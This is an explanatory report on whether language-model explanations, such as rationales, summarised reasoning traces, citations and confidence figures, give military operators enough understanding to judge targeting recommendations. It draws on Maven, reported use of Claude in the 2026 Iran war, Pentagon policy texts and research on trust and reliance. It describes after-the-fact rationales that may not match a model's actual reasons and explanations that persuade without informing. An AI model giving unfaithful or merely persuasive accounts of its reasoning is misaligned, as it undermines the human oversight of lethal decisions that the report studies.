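# Do language-model explanations give military operators enough understanding to exercise judgment?

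## What does a language model show a military operator when it recommends an action?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and armed forces now use them in decision-support systems, which provide information or recommendations while a person formally decides. Along with a recommendation, a language model can give reasons in fluent prose, point to sources and state a level of confidence. In this report, an operator is anyone, from analyst to commander, who must act on a machine recommendation, pass it on or reject it. Operators may have little else to help them assess the recommendation. Whether these statements give them enough understanding to exercise judgment depends partly on how the software generates the statements and which ones it displays.

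### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the input into tokens, strings of characters that are often a word or part of a word. The model then computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p(i) is the probability that token i comes next, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature, T, is a setting that whoever deploys the model can change. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, while a higher one makes other tokens more likely to be picked, so the same question can produce a different answer on a second try. Palantir's *Getting started*, a guide to the data company's tool for building chatbots,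 gives a range of 0 to 1 for the setting. The default, 0, produces the most repeatable answers, though they can still be wrong.

The scores depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training. Developers run the model on large amounts of text and adjust the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. They then reward answers that human raters or automatic checks approve. The trained model stores no separate record of the reasons for its answers, and it generates a sentence that begins with "because" by the same next-token computation as any other sentence.

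A language model on its own only outputs text. It becomes an agent when developers embed it in software that lets it carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as search or databases. When the model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as a search for radio intercepts near certain coordinates, the software runs it and adds the results to the model's input. The model then continues, sometimes after further requests, until it outputs a final answer.

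The model's answer depends heavily on the search. Palantir's *Retrieval context* describes one mode in which the software finds the K passages closest in meaning to the query and gives the model only those. If an intelligence report falls outside those K passages and no later search retrieves it, it has no effect on the answer, and nothing in the answer shows that it was left out.

A language model that recommends an action leaves the decision to a person, whereas a weapon that selects its own targets, once activated, finds and strikes them without a further human decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a definition of decision-support systems in which the software calculates and suggests, and a human expert accepts or rejects the suggestion. It counts among these systems Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generate targeting recommendations, and Ukraine's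 Delta, which consolidates battlefield sensor data. The output of a decision-support system can be as bare as a ranked list or a box on a map. A language model adds an argument in prose, which the operator reads before deciding.

### The forms an explanation takes

The following example is invented; no real system, place or strike stands behind it. An agent with access to an army's intelligence databases works through a night's reports on a contested town. It identifies a two-storey building on the northern edge as an enemy command post and refers it to a commander as a possible target. The commander's screen shows the designation, and beneath it:

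> Radio transmissions from the building match the pattern of a battalion headquarters. Vehicles with antenna masts have parked in the courtyard on three consecutive nights. There is no sign of civilian use.  
> Sources: signals summary 0417; imagery report 2280  
> Confidence: 85%

To produce its recommendation, the agent ran eleven searches, processed forty passages and generated several pages of intermediate text, none of which the commander sees.

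The reasoning trace is the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer. Developers train models to generate one because working through a problem in steps tends to improve the answer. Every token generated after the trace also depends on it. This makes the trace potentially the most informative of the written explanations, but commercial users seldom see all of it. By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed users of their main reasoning models a summary instead of the raw trace, while DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download and run, printed the trace in full.

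A summary of this sort is new text that a model, often not the one that did the work, generates from the trace. If the agent's trace contained a paragraph on whether the antennas might belong to a telephone exchange, the summary could leave it out, and the reader would not know that the question had come up.

The three sentences on the commander's screen are an after-the-fact rationale, an explanation written after the answer was chosen. In the invented case, the agent had already chosen "command post" when the software instructed it to justify the designation in three sentences. The model generated them the same way it generates any other text. Any user of a commercial chatbot can get a similar rationale by asking "why?". The procedure does not ensure that the sentences match the factors that produced the designation, a match that researchers call faithfulness. They may still match, but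 only experiments can establish how often.

A developer can have the model generate its reasons before or after the designation. The designation depends on the reasons if they come first, but cannot if they come afterward. The software can display both cases identically, so an operator may not be able to tell from the screen which order was used.

Source citations link to real documents, which makes them look more reliable, but the language model generates the pairing of each document with a sentence. According to Palantir's documentation for agent builders, a citation appears on the user's screen only if the model includes it in its response in a set format, and the model must be prompted to do so. The platform adds that prompt automatically for agents that draw on documents or on the Ontology, Palantir's structured representation of an organisation's data. For other agents, the builder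 must write it. In the invented example, two citations follow three sentences, and the commander cannot tell from the layout whether either citation bears on the claim about civilian use.

Software can also keep a log of what the agent's searches returned. In *Does AIP Agent Studio support Scanned document?*, a thread on Palantir's community forum, a respondent tells a builder to look for the retrieved content in a "view reasoning" panel and in the prompt as the model received it. Such a log is good evidence of what the model received because it doesn't depend on the model's own account. It would show the commander all forty passages, but not which of them determined the designation. Commercial chatbots that search the web display links in a similar way. Without a search tool, they generate any reference they give from their parameters alone.

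The figure of 85% could have come about in several ways:

- The model generated the characters "85%" as its next tokens. The same thing happens when a user asks a commercial chatbot how sure it is.
- The software computed the figure from the probabilities p(i) of the tokens in the answer. Those reflect how strongly the model favoured one wording, and several wordings can express the same claim.
- The software put the question to the model twenty times, and seventeen of the answers agreed.
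- A different program supplied it, such as an image classifier that scored the antenna masts. In that case the figure describes the vehicles and has no direct bearing on the building.

Commercial chatbots rarely give a confidence figure unless asked. An operator who reads "85% confident" without knowing where the figure came from does not know what it measures.

### The systems in use

The best-known military deployment is the Maven Smart System, the United States' main software platform for intelligence and targeting, whose main contractor is Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes what its users see. Maven merges many sources onto one map; US Central Command's version drew on 179 in 2024. Computer-vision models, which classify images and are not language models, put a yellow box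 around possible targets in satellite or drone video. The user can select a target, and a separate algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets to strike it. The user can then compare these assets by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike from the same interface.

Language models entered Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects them to an organisation's data. CSIS lists several tools built on it, including Maven Threads, which analyses documents that users upload, and Maven Agent Studio, which provides interactive assistants. In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir showed an analyst asking an assistant about battlefield conditions in ordinary language and receiving proposed courses of action, though the company was still planning the capabilities shown. The model behind the Maven tools was Anthropic's Claude, the first from a leading AI company to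 run on the classified networks that Maven uses.

Claude's part in the 2026 war with Iran is known mainly from newspaper reports with unnamed sources. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays the fullest, a Washington Post report in which two people familiar with the process said that Maven with Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets, given exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds, from the Guardian, that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Later accounts can sound more certain than this evidence allows. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, state as fact that Central Command used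 Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets, but the source they link is also the Washington Post. The reports also don't specify which outputs came from Claude and which from the computer-vision models or the ranking algorithm, and only a language model could have produced reasons in prose.

Claude's future in Maven is uncertain. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", but a federal judge ruled that designation illegal in late August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear whose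 models, if any, Maven would use.

Agent Network comes closer to the invented example. The Pentagon announced it on June 25, 2026. Its agents will analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, starting with military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The official release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* (DOW is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders. It also says that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. The tool's progress since the announcement is hard to establish. The Pentagon had set a July deadline for first demonstrations of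 the group of projects that includes Agent Network, but Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed it and had not commented on the projects' status.

Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and on August 31, 2026 the department added xAI's Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. The department counts 1.7 million users, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (2026). OpenAI's announcement of its plans, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), listed tasks such as summarising policy documents and drafting contracts. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told reporters that they did not want the portal's models used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). But one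 OpenAI official suggested that Northern Command might use ChatGPT Mil for planning and resource allocation, so its output may still affect what a commander later reads.

### What these systems display

Little public information exists about the explanations themselves. CSIS describes Maven's map, boxes and comparison of strike assets in some detail but mentions no rationale, citation or confidence figure beside a recommendation. The closest thing to evidence is Palantir's commercial documentation, because Maven gets its language-model functions from the same platform. According to a reply in *Getting Started with AIP Agents*, another thread on the company's forum, an agent can answer with citations from documents that a builder has uploaded, such as manuals. A Maven assistant could presumably show citations and a list of retrieved passages, but it is not public whether any unit has configured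 one to do so for targeting.

The Agent Network release promises "clearly presented options" but doesn't describe what accompanies them. The Department of War's release on ChatGPT Mil lists chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that users set up for particular tasks) and promises a "familiar commercial experience". That suggests it includes the civilian product's summaries and links, but the release doesn't mention either. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports from the Pentagon's announcement that users of the military version of Grok can choose between reasoning levels named auto, fast and expert. The level affects how the model works on a question, but we can't tell from it how much of that work the user can read.

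Even a model's developer may be unable to fill these gaps. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school. His remark does not establish that Claude had any role. The invented command-post screen is a generous assumption because, although commercial software can produce every element on it, nobody has publicly documented a fielded targeting system that shows a commander a rationale, citations and a confidence figure together.

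## What must an operator understand to exercise judgment?

If a fielded system showed a commander everything on the invented command-post screen, whether that was enough would depend on what the commander has to understand. An operator understands a recommendation if they can say what it is based on, what would change it and when it would be wrong. Judging whether a building is a headquarters doesn't require following the billions of calculations behind a language model's answer, which nobody can do. An operator can act on a recommendation without understanding it, or understand it fully and still refuse.

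### Four things an operator could understand

An operator can learn a system's general limits before receiving a particular recommendation. In the command-post example, the commander might know from training that the agent processes only the passages its searches return, or that testers found it weak at telling military radio traffic from civilian. This knowledge helps the commander decide how much the agent's output usually needs to be checked, but it can't establish whether this building is a command post.

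The evidence for the recommendation is in signals summary 0417 and imagery report 2280. The commander would need to know what the two documents contain, how old they are and whether they are independent. If an imagery analyst looked at the courtyard only because of the signals summary, and relied on it to interpret the antenna masts, the two documents together are weaker evidence than they seem.

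The designation also depends on assumptions and leaves out alternatives. "There is no sign of civilian use" supports it only if someone looked for civilians at hours when they would have been visible. The masts and transmissions might also fit a telephone exchange, a decoy or a relay station whose headquarters is elsewhere. A commander who knows that the agent never searched for records of the town's telephone network can send someone to check them, but the three sentences on the screen don't show that this is worth doing.

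Finally, the commander must know what would make this recommendation wrong. The designation is wrong if the headquarters moved out after the last image, and the claim about civilian use is wrong if families are sheltering in the cellar. A commander who knows these conditions knows what to look for on a fresh drone pass. An experienced officer can work out some of them without the model, from knowledge of how headquarters and civilians behave in a contested town.

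### What the official texts require

The main American text, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping that phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. The directive is more specific about interfaces, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators". For example, an interface should clearly indicate which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. It must also report the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator could have all of this and still not know why the system had selected a particular building.

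A separate clause calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". In an annotated copy of the directive, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) notes that this wording was new. He links it to the rise of deep learning, which underlies today's language models and whose workings are hard to explain. But the clause covers technologies and data sources, not individual recommendations, and the "relevant personnel" could be engineers or testers instead of the operator.

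The directive also excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". The directive covers a guided munition that selects its own target. Unless the department treats the software as part of the weapon, it appears not to cover a language model that recommends a building as a target to a commander, who then orders an airstrike.

It is unclear whether the 2023 directive is still current. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline passed in early September. An English version of the report, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says that in April the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine, still unreleased, on how US forces choose targets. The doctrine describes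 a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions, but does not provide them.

The AI ethical principles that the Secretary of Defense adopted in 2020 apply to the department's AI in general, including decision-support software. The principle named "traceable" requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Pentagon strategy documents leave decisions to military leaders and authorised personnel. Leaving decisions to them does not establish what they must know about a recommendation before deciding.

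The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, also covers more than weapons. Under the provision that Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train people who use or approve military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". This training is meant to help them make judgments suited to the context and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, but it is not legally binding.

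Britain's policy covers AI-enabled systems of all kinds. One of the AI ethical principles that the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2022 is that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. A single recommendation is an output, so this goes further than the American wording, though "appropriately" does not specify how much an operator must know. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) calls JSP 936 Part 1, published in 2024, the ministry's principal framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. Each part of the ministry has nominated a senior officer to make sure that it can show how it has addressed the ethical principles.

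A group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, has been drafting text on autonomous weapons. The text does not cover systems that only advise. Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 draft under which states would "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft is not binding, and it is unclear whether the clause has survived later negotiations.

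| Text | Reaches decision-support systems? | What it requires people to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, weapon systems only | How to operate the system; its technologies and data sources |
| Pentagon AI ethical principles | Yes | The technology and how it operates, in general |
| Political Declaration | Yes | General limits |
| JSP 936 and the UK principles | Yes | The system and its outputs, so possibly the evidence for a recommendation |
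| Draft under the weapons convention | No, autonomous weapons only | Nothing specific in the clause on automation bias |

None of these provisions expressly requires an operator to know the assumptions behind a recommendation, the alternatives to it or the conditions under which it would be wrong. One likely reason is that an armed force can test a system's general limits once and teach them to everyone, but someone has to supply this information again for each recommendation.

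### Do operators need explanations at all?

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), West Point professor Scott Sullivan bases the legal case for explanations on the law of targeting, which binds a commander whatever software produced the recommendation. Commanders must use reasonable judgment to distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible steps to verify that a target is military. Sullivan argues that they can hardly do so without knowing what information the system used to identify the target and how it weighed that information. Commanders must also weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which shifts as the campaign develops. If software has already done this weighing in a way the commander can't examine, the commander has lost control of a judgment that the law treats as human.

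Sullivan objects that governments have moved away from explainability. NATO's first AI strategy made it a core principle, but the revised version set no goals for achieving it. The Political Declaration doesn't mention it, and calls only for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

His argument supports access to evidence more strongly than it supports explainable models. The commander could verify the command post designation by reading the two reports and ordering another drone pass, without knowing how the model derived it from forty passages. How the model weighed the evidence matters most if the commander adopts its assessment instead of making a separate one.

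Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that explanations help the people who use a system. He thinks they mainly help engineers who design it or investigate its failures, and that operators need to predict when it will and won't work. For example, an anti-radiation missile homes in on signals typical of radar stations and jammers, and a soldier can use it responsibly without being able to explain each choice of target. Wood compares more advanced systems to animals in combat roles and argues that close teamwork between people and machines matters more than explanation. He also fears that explanations could become a formality, because people may think a system that seems explainable is safe to use with less care.

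Wood's alternative still requires a good deal of understanding, since an operator who can predict when a system will fail knows its general limits and some of the conditions under which it would be wrong. His argument fits weapons with a narrow task better than it fits language models. A handler sees the same animal do similar work many times and often finds out whether it was right. A language-model agent may assess a building one night and a supply route the next, and its users may never learn whether an earlier designation was correct. They therefore have much less experience to help them predict when it will fail.

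In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, call for transparent and explainable systems, largely because armed forces have to buy their systems from companies. They warn that companies may keep their methods secret to protect a commercial advantage, and a ministry then can't tell what is happening inside the product. They suggest contracts that let trusted government partners audit the software while keeping it closed to the wider market. They also want armed forces to build up their own expertise. They leave open what kind of explanation a commander needs, which they say depends on the operational and legal context. Their technical examples, such as object detection and drone swarms, don't involve language models. Their position is closer to Wood's than their title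 suggests, because much of the understanding they want belongs to people who examine a system before operators receive it.

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, want commanders to be able to act on advice that nobody can explain to them. They predict that advanced AI will produce better strategies than people can, and that the most creative ones will be the hardest to understand. Their evidence comes mostly from game-playing programs, which are not language models. AlphaGo, for instance, once made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. Hill and Blair also warn that an AI's rationale, like a parent's story about Santa Claus, can be comforting but unrelated to what really happened.

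One proposal is to give the same problem to several independently developed AIs instead of relying on explanations. If the answers agree, the recommendation goes to the commander, and if they conflict, a person investigates. The idea comes from artillery units, which fire only when independent calculations match within a set tolerance.

The value of such agreement depends on whether the systems make independent mistakes. If three models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all fail in the same cases, the figure is still 10%. Three agents with access to the same intelligence databases would probably all retrieve signals summary 0417, and an error in it could appear in all three answers.

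The cross-check also works against the kind of advice that Hill and Blair want commanders to accept. Their main example is Ulysses Grant's 1863 plan to capture Vicksburg by leaving his supply lines behind. William Sherman, a capable general, thought it reckless, but it worked. Independent advisers would probably have disagreed about such a plan. Someone would then have had to choose between them by examining the evidence, the assumptions and the ways each plan could fail, which the cross-check was supposed to spare the commander from doing.

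Commanders already act on advice they can't fully reconstruct, which is the broader argument behind the Vicksburg story. They accept a weather forecast or an analyst's reading of an image without being able to repeat the work. But Sherman was following orders, not taking advice. The orders came from Grant, a superior he knew and trusted, who bore responsibility for the plan.

A commander can question a human adviser and hold them to account. An analyst who had identified a target as a command post could say whether she had considered that it might be a telephone exchange, or admit that she hadn't checked. If she made up an answer, she would risk her career. An operator can ask a language model the same question, but the model generates its answer the same way it generates any other text, and no one can discipline it for being wrong. Responsibility stays with the commander and the people who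 approved the software.

This reply is sound, but it can make human advice look better than it is. People also give mistaken accounts of how they reached a judgment, and in a large headquarters the commander may never meet the analyst. Staff protect the commander because they can trace a report to its author, obtain the original image and ask what else the author considered. Software that logs the retrieved documents can offer part of this protection if someone has the duty and the time to examine them. Operators can therefore do without a full account of a human or machine adviser's thinking, but they still need access to the evidence and the alternatives.

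### How far the Pentagon has followed its own principles

Knowledge of a system's general limits has to come from testing, monitoring and training. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of how far ten Pentagon AI projects followed six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 department memo. The tenets stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but the review's director told NPR that they are not binding (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, on the site of member station KJZZ).

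The ten projects came from a portfolio of more than 300 and included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Most of the officials who answered the survey reported at least initial steps towards following the tenets. But four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. We should treat these figures with some caution because GAO relied on the answers of officials involved in building the systems, and some projects were at an early stage. We also can't tell from the survey whether operators understood the systems they used.

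The department-wide findings suggest that the Pentagon has too few people to carry out its plan for responsible AI. By April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and GAO warned that it could lapse again without a charter. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that another lapse could leave the department unable to quickly resolve problems such as inconsistent interpretations of its guidance.

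Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that to exercise judgment over military AI, people need a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, which comes from development, testing and training. The Pentagon agreed to issue a charter and address the staffing shortage, but GAO told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by October 22. Officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being restructured.

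## How does understanding a recommendation differ from trusting it?

The Pentagon lacks staff for the testing and training that would give operators better grounds for trusting or distrusting a system. But operators usually trust or distrust a system as a whole, and they have to decide about one recommendation at a time. An operator can trust a system without understanding what it recommends, and vice versa.

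### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, a widely cited 2004 review, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a recommendation. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator who trusts a system may still not use it if time is short or if using it takes more effort than it saves.

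People also rely on advice they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A commander with two minutes to decide and no other information might accept the command-post designation for the same reason. Trust questionnaires are therefore a weak guide to whether people will follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

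Lee and See distinguish relying on automation too much from relying on it too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. To avoid both errors, people have to match their trust to what the system can do. Their trust should also differ between the system's functions and change as conditions change. A commander might reasonably trust the command-post agent to find relevant reports but not to interpret antenna masts.

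More trust does not necessarily make people worse at noticing failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest, only as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust when a system's performance changes.

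### Appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate, on the usual definition, when a person follows correct recommendations and rejects wrong ones. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues have people decide on their own first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. They calculate two proportions:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the correct answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
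- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the correct answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

They leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these can't show whether the person relied on the advice. They also set a demanding standard, calling reliance appropriate overall only if the person with AI advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Other researchers define appropriate reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and sorted their definitions into three competing views.

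Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, in which case they may only need to know how accurate it is. Or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases, and then they need help judging individual cases.

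### Understanding as the ability to answer "what if" questions

Philosophers who study understanding often describe it as an ability. Stephen Grimm holds that understanding why something is so means grasping what it depends on, which lets a person say what would have happened if things had been different. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills says that a person who understands can follow someone else's explanation, put it in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons, both in the original case and in a similar new one. Grimm and Hills disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge, but that matters little here.

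Hills contrasts understanding why with knowing why, which a person can learn by being told. A commander who has read that vehicles with antenna masts were parked in the courtyard on three consecutive nights can repeat this as the reason for the designation. To understand the designation, the commander must be able to say whether it would still hold if the vehicles had stayed for one night, or if they had belonged to a telephone company.

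Each of these "what if" questions can be about the building or about the agent. A signals officer may know that a single night's parking would be poor evidence of a headquarters but not know whether the agent would still have designated the building as one. Not knowing this matters mainly if the officer adopts the agent's assessment instead of making their own.

Trust can be justified without this kind of understanding. An artillery observer may not know how a laser rangefinder works, or why it reads 2,140 metres instead of 2,200. The observer can still trust the reading if the army has tested the instrument against surveyed distances in similar conditions. Lee and See argue that trust is especially useful when a system is too complex to understand completely.

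Understanding can also justify distrust. Suppose an army uses a simple program that marks a building as a headquarters whenever a drone image shows three or more antenna masts. An officer who knows this rule can answer any "what if" question about the program. For example, they know it won't mark a building with two masts, and will wrongly mark one if it mistakes three television aerials for masts. If the enemy has learned the rule and started putting up dummy masts, the officer's understanding of the rule gives them good reason to distrust the program.

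### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory can separate Guo and colleagues' two problems. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) applies it to people who check AI output for errors and unfairness.

For an operator who accepts or rejects recommendations, the theory starts from two rates. H is the proportion of correct recommendations the operator accepts, and F is the proportion of wrong ones they accept. Discrimination, or how well the operator tells correct from wrong, is

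d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. An operator who accepts correct and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of 0. The acceptance threshold, or how readily the operator accepts any recommendation, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The lower c is, the more readily the operator accepts recommendations. The formulas assume that how convincing recommendations seem follows a normal distribution, with the same spread for correct and wrong ones. They also assume that correct recommendations seem more convincing on average if the operator can tell the two apart at all.

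Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 correct and 20 wrong. Operator A accepts 95% of both kinds. Operator B accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The table's last row shows what happens if a persuasive explanation with each recommendation leads B to accept more of them without making B any better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

| | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Right decisions | Wrong share of accepted | d′ |
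|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 76 | 19 | 4 | 1 | 77 | 20% | 0 |
| Operator B | 72 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 86 | 8% | 1.8 |
| B with persuasive explanations | 78 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 87 | 12% | 1.8 |

Operator A makes 77 right decisions, three fewer than A would have made by accepting all 100 recommendations unread. A fifth of the recommendations A accepts are wrong, the same proportion as in the system's output, so A's review does not make an accepted recommendation any more likely to be right. Operator B makes nine more right decisions than A and accepts far fewer wrong recommendations.

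With persuasive explanations, B's total rises from 86 to 87, but B accepts 11 wrong recommendations instead of 6. The total rises only because most recommendations are correct. An evaluator who looked only at the total would conclude that the explanations had helped a little. If the enemy started using decoys and only 50 of the next 100 recommendations were correct, B would make about 72 right decisions with the new threshold, compared with 80 with the old one.

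In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations slightly raised the overall score for appropriate reliance, but their effect on whether people followed advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati describe some language-model explanations as "persuasive but not informative" in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026).

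The threshold for accepting a recommendation still matters. If accepting a wrong target is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, B should be much stricter. With the best threshold for B's level of discrimination, B would accept about 65% of the correct recommendations and 8% of the wrong ones. But a commander can make operators stricter without explaining any recommendations, by ordering them to reject anything doubtful. An explanation that only makes operators stricter or more lenient leaves them no better at judging which recommendations are wrong.

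An operator can also discriminate well without understanding. B might have noticed that the system's recommendations are usually wrong on foggy nights and reject them all on those nights, without knowing why fog matters. This would work until someone fixed the fog problem or a different problem appeared. A commander may also understand that the command-post designation is wrong if the headquarters moved out yesterday, but have no drone available to check whether it did. Understanding improves discrimination only if the operator can find out whether the conditions for an error are present.

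### Feeling that one understands

Operators may also believe they understand a recommendation when they don't. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this effect the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote detailed, step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices work and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and they showed further gaps when asked questions that required knowledge of the mechanism.

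Rozenblit and Keil also checked whether people lose confidence after any difficult test. When participants had to recall facts, describe procedures or retell the plots of films, their ratings fell much less or not at all. The illusion seems strongest for explanations of how things work. One likely reason is that people can see or name a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how they work together.

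Michael Chromik and colleagues found a similar effect with explanations of an AI system in 2021. They studied 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers, none of them technical specialists. Participants saw how much each part of the input had contributed to individual predictions, and had to work out from this how the system behaved in general. They became less confident in their understanding once the researchers tested it. The system was not a language model, and its explanations were mostly numerical. Fluent prose might produce a stronger illusion because it is easier to read, but the researchers didn't test this.

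People have the illusion about human experts too. Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge reported in 2021 that people overestimated their understanding of how doctors make medical decisions. Feeling that they understood doctors better than algorithms made people less willing to use the algorithms. A commander may likewise feel that they understand an intelligence analyst's judgment mainly because the analyst is a person.

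All of these participants were civilians, and officers who routinely defend their assessments to superiors may be less prone to the illusion. Still, a commander's claim to understand why the agent designated the building is weak evidence that they do. The three sentences on the screen mention a radio pattern and some vehicles, but a commander who tries to explain how these facts rule out a telephone exchange may find that they can't.

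### How a military author frames the question

In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026) asks when commanders can trust a language model. The study is part of the Walker Papers, a series by US Air Force officers, and the views are Perry's own. He compares language models to junior lieutenants and proposes judging them on three qualities officers already look for in subordinates. "Character" is how well a model's output fits military ethics and aims, "competence" is its accuracy and reliability under pressure, and "control" is people's ability to override, audit and understand it.

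This framing has advantages. Commanders can't examine everything they act on, so they need to know how well a system has performed in tests. Perry gives the most weight to factual accuracy, including accuracy when a prompt contains false information, which matters for an agent that handles enemy deceptions. He also stresses that trust depends on the setting, because a model that does well in research and development may not do well in combat. He warns readers not to mistake a polished answer for a wise one.

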